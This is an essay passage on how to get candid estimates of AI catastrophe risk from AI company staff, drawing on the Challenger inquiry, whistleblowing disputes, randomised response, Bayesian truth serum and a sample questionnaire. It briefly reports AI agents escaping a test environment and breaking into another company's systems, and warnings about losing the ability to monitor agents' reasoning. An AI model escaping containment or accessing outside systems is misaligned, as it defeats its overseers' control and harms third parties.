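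A researcher who also cares about everyone else would count a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people as 8,000 expected deaths, which few people would knowingly cause for a salary. The researcher could still stay in good conscience if they thought that a replacement would do the same work just as quickly, or that their presence reduced the risk from the company by more than their work added to it.

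Both beliefs are plausible for some jobs, and convenient for someone who wants to stay. Hubinger's team looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's safety methods, so Hubinger can, without contradiction, put the risk above 10% and think that leaving would raise it. To justify staying, a researcher who makes models more capable needs some version of the argument that rivals would build them anyway, which is the argument Coxon asked colleagues to question. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind and took part in Palisade's project, thinks AI companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and that a company doing something very dangerous should simply slow down.

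Resigning is somewhat better evidence than staying, because it costs money and so suggests that the person is sincere, but it doesn't reveal a probability either. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may leave because they think even that is unforgivable, while someone who puts it at 50% may stay because they want to be present for important decisions. To interpret either decision, an outsider would need to know how large the person thinks the risk is and how much they think their own work changes it. Nobody has systematically asked the staff of the leading developers either question.

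## Ways to get candid estimates from staff

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle near 1 in 100, while management put it near 1 in 100,000. He reported these estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report.

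### Feynman's slips of paper

At the NASA centre responsible for the shuttle's main engines, Feynman asked to talk to a couple of engineers without managers. Managers came anyway, with a long presentation. Two hours into it, Feynman handed everyone a piece of paper and asked them to write down the chance that a flight would fail because of its engines.

According to Feynman's account in Physics Today (1988), three engineers each wrote down estimates of roughly 1 in 200. The one manager who answered wrote "Cannot quantify" and described how NASA determines reliability. When Feynman pressed him for a number, he said "100 percent", then "minus epsilon", and finally gave epsilon as 1 in 100,000.

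The figure of 1 in 100 for the whole shuttle came from Louis Ullian, who had to decide whether it should carry explosives so that ground controllers could destroy it if it headed for a city. He found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25, then lowered that rate to allow for later improvements. Senior NASA officials told him to leave the explosives off, saying the risk was only 1 in 100,000. At that rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one.

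The strengths of Feynman's method were that he asked one specific question and that everybody wrote an answer before hearing anyone else's. But the answers weren't secret, since managers were in the room and Feynman then showed one of them what the engineers had written. The engineers were also answering after the accident, when a low estimate had become hard to defend, so nobody knows what they would have written a few months earlier.

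The engineers disagreed with one another, not only with managers, and those who had built the engines trusted them most. Feynman reports that engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while those at NASA's own centre said 1 in 300 and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The record therefore rules out management's figure for the whole shuttle, but it doesn't show whether the three engineers were right about the engines, which caused neither loss. A failed booster seal destroyed Challenger, and foam that hit the wing led to the loss of Columbia in 2003. Even if the engines had carried a 1 in 200 risk, there was a 51% chance that 135 flights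 would pass without an engine failure destroying a shuttle. Better support for the engineers is that the engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running.

The engineers also appear to have been too optimistic about the shuttle as a whole. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used what NASA had learned in 30 years to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. An article quoted by collectSPACE gives the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the loss of Challenger. If those figures are right, NASA had about a 7% chance of getting through the first 24 flights without a loss, and the engineers' estimate, though a thousand times higher than management's, was still about ten times too low.

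More candour alone couldn't have made risk estimates accurate before the Challenger flight. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, estimate that even a detailed analysis just before the flight would have understated the risk about fivefold, because nobody yet appreciated some of the main dangers.

A private survey helps only if someone outside management sees the result, because management can disregard high risk estimates, as NASA's did. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the NASA engineer Harry Jones describes an early study in which rockets like the shuttle's boosters had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA "decided to assume" a rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000 instead. During the earlier Apollo programme, a NASA analysis had put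 the chance of success below 5%, and the agency's head stopped such work for fear of the harm the numbers could do.

### Why staff may keep quiet

Leaving names off a form doesn't hide people in a small team. Suppose a company publishes an average estimate of 12% for a team of eight. One member resigns, the company repeats the survey, and the average for the other seven is 7%. If they all gave the same answers as before, the person who left must have said

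8 × 12 − 7 × 7 = 47%.

Written reasons can also identify people, because colleagues know each other's favourite arguments.

Contracts and shares also deter staff from being candid. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

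Five of the 13 signatories still worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. Of those five, Neel Nanda of DeepMind signed by name and the four OpenAI employees stayed anonymous. The signatories wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to tolerate open criticism, and to set up a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted protection for people who go public after other routes have failed.

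The month before, Vox had reported that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the standard exit papers would change, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. OpenAI has since told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that it has no such clauses except where both sides agree not to disparage each other. It still has confidentiality clauses that could limit some public statements, though not reports to regulators.

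Giving a number on an anonymous form would probably not break any of these agreements, but someone whose wealth is mostly in company shares may not want to take the risk.

Staff also fear being fired. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment in July and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. In posts reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he was told verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details of what he had said. He believed the real reason was months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

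OpenAI disputes this. The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an October 2026 Associated Press report carried by Scripps News. In its full statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It gave no further details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers maintain in their letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

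Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, but the effect on other staff depends on what they believe happened. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that on 10 September Balesni had posted, as an OpenAI employee, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. No public evidence connects that post to the dismissal, and employees elsewhere had posted similar figures. But a colleague deciding what to write on a survey may remember that the dismissal came a few weeks after the post.

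Some staff do speak out, though. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports that, according to the three researchers' letter, nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown. A person may feel safer signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues than being the only member of a team to give an estimate of 50%.

### Randomised response

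In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a way to ask sensitive questions without learning any individual's answer. Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015), in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, found surprisingly few applications of the method half a century later.

Suppose a survey asks staff at AI developers whether they see at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years. Each person first rolls a die in private. Anyone who rolls a one must say yes, anyone who rolls a six must say no, and everyone else answers truthfully. A colleague who sees a "yes" can't tell whether it was the person's own answer or one required by the die.

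The organisers can still work out the overall share. If a share π of the staff would truthfully say yes, the share λ who do say yes should be

λ = 1/6 + (4/6) × π, so π = (λ − 1/6) / (4/6).

If 40% of 120 staff say yes, the estimated true share is (0.4 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 35%.

The cost is precision. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 120) / (4/6) ≈ 0.067,

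or nearly 7 percentage points. If the same staff answered a direct question honestly and 35% said yes, it would be √(0.35 × 0.65 / 120), or about 4 points. The 95% range is therefore roughly 22% to 48% with the die, compared with 26% to 44% without it. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 285 people.

The protection is also only partial. Someone who holds the worrying view says yes five times in six, and someone who doesn't says yes one time in six. If 35% of staff hold the view, a manager who sees a person's "yes" should be 73% sure that the person holds it. The organisers could protect people better by requiring an honest answer on only two faces of the die, a "yes" on two others and a "no" on the remaining two. The manager should then be only 52% sure, but the standard error of the estimated share would double to about 14 points.

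Direct questions may be more biased, but answers to indirect ones vary more by chance (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020). For the 120 staff, the die is worth using if it completely removes a fear that would otherwise lower the share who say yes by more than about 5 points.

Evidence on whether randomised response makes people more candid is mixed. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on abortion. Official results showed that 65% of voters in the counties studied had voted no, but only 30% of respondents admitted it when asked directly. Randomised response came much closer to the true figure and was one of the two least biased methods they tried. However, about 8% mistakenly said no to a practice question to which everyone should have said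 yes.

*More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) used a stricter test, comparing people's answers with their actual behavior. Its 6,505 participants, recruited online, played a dice game in which they could cheat to win $2. In one version, players predicted a roll in secret and then said whether they had been right. Only a sixth should have won, so the surplus of winners showed how many had lied. In the other version, the computer recorded every roll.

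The researchers then asked the players whether they had been honest. Forcing some answers at random, as the die does, didn't reduce false answers compared with asking directly. Another variant led more cheats to confess, but also led more honest players to say they had cheated. Comparing only the totals would have made those false confessions look like an improvement. Höglinger and Jann also cite a review of studies up to 2000, in which randomised response gave more valid answers on average, but the results were very inconsistent.

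One weakness is that people dislike giving an incriminating answer because of a die roll. If a quarter of the staff who roll a one say no instead of yes, the estimate would drop from 35% to about 29%, even if everyone else followed the rules. AI researchers should find the instructions easy, but they can also work out that a "yes" still counts against them.

The method is also poor at detecting rare opinions. If only 2% of the 120 staff held a view, the standard error would still be about 5 points, so the survey couldn't distinguish 2% from 10%. A yes-or-no answer also shows only whether someone's estimate is above a threshold. Feynman would have learned much less if he had asked only whether the risk was above 1 in 1,000.

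### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist at MIT, proposed in 2004 to pay people for honest answers that nobody can check. Respondents give their own answer and predict how common each answer will be. The method, known as Bayesian truth serum, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

A person who chooses answer *k* receives

ln(*x̄ₖ* / *ȳₖ*) + α × Σ *x̄ⱼ* ln(*yⱼ* / *x̄ⱼ*).

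Here *x̄ₖ* is the share of people who chose *k*, and *ȳₖ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. In the second part, *yⱼ* is the person's own prediction for answer *j*, and Σ sums over all possible answers. The positive number α sets how much predictions count. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, so it works like the logarithmic score for forecasts.

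The first part relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose staff start out thinking it equally likely that 50% or 10% of people at their company privately see a high risk. Someone who sees a high risk should then be 83% sure that the figure is 50%, and predict that 43% of colleagues will say yes. Someone who doesn't should think the 50% figure only 36% likely, and predict that 24% will say yes.

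If the company is worried and everyone is honest, 50% say yes, but the geometric mean of their predictions is only 32.4%. The first part of the formula then pays 0.43 for a yes and −0.27 for a no. If the company is calm, a yes gets −0.95 and a no gets 0.20. Weighting these by how likely each person thinks the two cases are gives the average scores they should expect:

| What the person believes | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
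| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk is high | 0.20 | −0.19 |
| The risk is not high | −0.45 | 0.03 |

Everyone expects to do best by telling the truth, even though the organisers never learn whether the risk is high.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tested this method on more than 2,000 psychologists, asking about dubious research practices that they had reason to conceal, and published the results in 2012. They told some participants that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful the method judged their answers to be. In that group 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others.

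More confessions probably meant more honesty, but as with the dice games, a higher total doesn't prove it. The participants also didn't see the formula at work. They may have responded to being told that lies would reduce the donation, in which case a simpler promise might have worked just as well.

The incentive has other limits. Prelec's proof needs a large group whose members start from similar assumptions about one another, so it wouldn't cover a survey of 16 people. Honest answers are one stable outcome, but staff all agreeing to say no is another. The method also rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, so engineers who all underestimate a danger for the same reason can all score well, as can forecasters who earn prizes for predicting one another.

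A prize is also small compared with what employees could lose if a candid answer damaged their careers. Someone who fears losing shares worth a million dollars won't take that risk for $100. Paying individuals also requires the organisers to know who gave the winning answers. A donation to charity, as in the psychologists' survey, avoids individual payments.

Staff's predictions of their colleagues' answers may be useful even without payment. If 30% of staff say the risk is high but the typical prediction is 10%, people are underestimating how many colleagues share their worry. This would suggest that they don't discuss it openly.

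### Outside surveys, internal markets and reporting channels

Staff may trust an outside organisation more than their employer, but outsiders find it harder to reach staff and to know how many they have reached, as in the 2021 survey of safety researchers.

The AI Whistleblowing Initiative (AIWI) runs an anonymous survey for staff of six leading AI companies. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI doesn't record IP addresses, and recommends using a personal device on a private network. To exclude impostors, it asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer and looks for suspicious patterns in how people complete the form.

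Protecting respondents' privacy conflicts with checking that they are genuine. AIWI promises not to collect metadata, but also says it monitors metadata on survey completion to check that respondents are genuine. It may mean two different kinds of data, but a nervous employee might not assume so. The survey covers barriers to speaking up and how companies handle concerns, but not the probability of a catastrophe. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results.

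Companies can make such work harder. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one AI company sent the group a cease-and-desist letter after it campaigned for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. If a company cooperated with an outside survey, the surveyors could invite every employee and report a proper response rate. But the company would then have some influence over the survey, as Anthropic did over METR's review, so both sides would need to agree on who can block what before anyone answers.

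Internal forecasting markets let employees bet on what will happen at their company. The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed industrial firm, and reported in 2015 that the markets' forecasts had an average squared error up to 25% lower than experts' forecasts. Google's market was too optimistic, which matters if a company wants to hear bad news, but its biases shrank as traders gained experience.

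Those markets worked because employees soon learned the answers to questions about sales or launch dates. A market on human extinction wouldn't work, but an AI developer could run one on whether a model will get out of a test environment in the next six months. The developer would have to exclude people who could cause such an incident or hide it. It would also have a record of who had bet that a model would get out, unless an outside body ran the market and kept the names to itself.

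Protected reporting channels can bring a serious problem to light, but they can't show what most staff think, because only people with something to report use them. OpenAI published its policy for such reports in October 2024. Transformer notes that the reports go through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company. It adds that OpenAI hadn't committed to publishing how often staff use the channel or what happens to their reports. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether the channel works.

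OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all told the Future of Life Institute that staff can report anonymously. But OpenAI and xAI had no deadlines for replying to or resolving a report, and xAI's policy didn't list any specific forms of prohibited retaliation. The companies were describing their own rules, so their answers don't show how managers treat people who report.

American aviation has a channel with a much longer record. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others on behalf of the aviation regulator, so people don't have to confess to the body that could punish them. NASA removes the names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if people report them promptly. The system has received well over a million reports and has alerted airlines and officials to many hazards. However, many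 incidents go unreported, so nobody can use the reports to calculate how common a hazard is.

A reporting channel also has to suit the people who know about the problems. At the Kennedy Space Center, Feynman met workmen who assembled the shuttle's boosters and had many ideas about what was wrong. Few of those ideas reached their superiors, because the workmen had to report in writing and many didn't know how to write a good memo.

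### A sample questionnaire

An outside body could send the following form to all of an AI developer's technical staff through anonymous links. It would tell them only that the survey is about the effects of AI, that very small and very large answers are both useful, and that they can skip any question.

1. What is the probability that, by the end of 2036, an event will begin that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, and that would not have happened without AI? Type any number from 0% to 100%, with as many decimals as you like, or fill in "1 in ___". If you can't give a number, please say why.
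2. What is the probability that such an event will involve an AI system that your employer developed?
3. What is the strongest evidence you know of for a higher answer to question 1, and for a lower one?
4. What is the probability that, by the end of 2027, your employer will confirm a new case of one of its models entering an outside computer system without permission?
5. If you left your job and your employer replaced you as usual, would your answer to question 1 rise, fall or stay about the same? By how much?
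6. What percentage of your technical colleagues will answer 1% or more to question 1?

The form would show each answer to question 1 in both formats, so that people can correct mistakes. The true answer to question 4 will be known soon enough to score staff's estimates. The scores may show whether staff as a group expect too few or too many incidents, though they won't validate anyone's estimate of a catastrophe. Answers to question 5 would help outsiders interpret a decision to stay in the job.

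If some answers suggest that people misunderstood a question, the organisers would send the same clarification to everyone and let them all revise their answers. They would not contact individuals, to avoid the one-sided follow-up that METR criticised in Anthropic's survey.

Before sending the form, the organisers and the company would sign and publish these rules:

- The organisers will publish the results on a fixed date, whatever they are, with the full wording, the number of people invited and the response rate.
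- They will report the median, the quartiles, and the share of answers above 1 in a million, 1 in 1,000, 1% and 10%.
- They will not report separate results for groups of fewer than 20, or any pair of results that would let readers work out one person's answer by subtraction.
- They will paraphrase the reasons people give, and keep the originals from the employer.
- The company may ask them to remove trade secrets, but may not change or block the results.

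Some of these choices have better support than others.

| Feature | What supports it |
| --- | --- |
| Written answers, with no interviewer | Evidence. Höglinger and Jann cite a study of graduates in which false answers about poor grades were most common when an interviewer was on the phone, though still common online |
| A defined harm and period | Evidence that wording changes estimates, but none on which wording makes staff most candid |
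| Free numerical answers in two formats | Evidence that the format matters, but none on which gives the most accurate estimates of tiny risks |
| Predicting colleagues' answers | Some evidence when linked to a reward, as with the psychologists. Asking without one is a judgement |
| An outside organiser | Mostly judgement, with some support from aviation |
| Written reasons | Judgement. They can reveal a misread question, but may also identify the writer |
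| The same clarification for everyone | Judgement, based on METR's criticism |
| A minimum group size of 20 | Judgement. Arithmetic shows the danger of small groups, but not where to draw the line |
| Publication rules fixed beforehand | Judgement |

The questionnaire leaves out randomised response, because the evidence for it is too inconsistent to justify giving up numerical answers.

A developer could test whether staff are candid with it by randomly sending half of them a form run by the company and the other half the same form run by an outsider. If 300 people answered each version and about a third of them put the risk at 1% or more, a gap of over 8 percentage points between the halves would be unlikely to arise by chance. A higher share in the outsider's half would suggest that staff were holding back from their employer.
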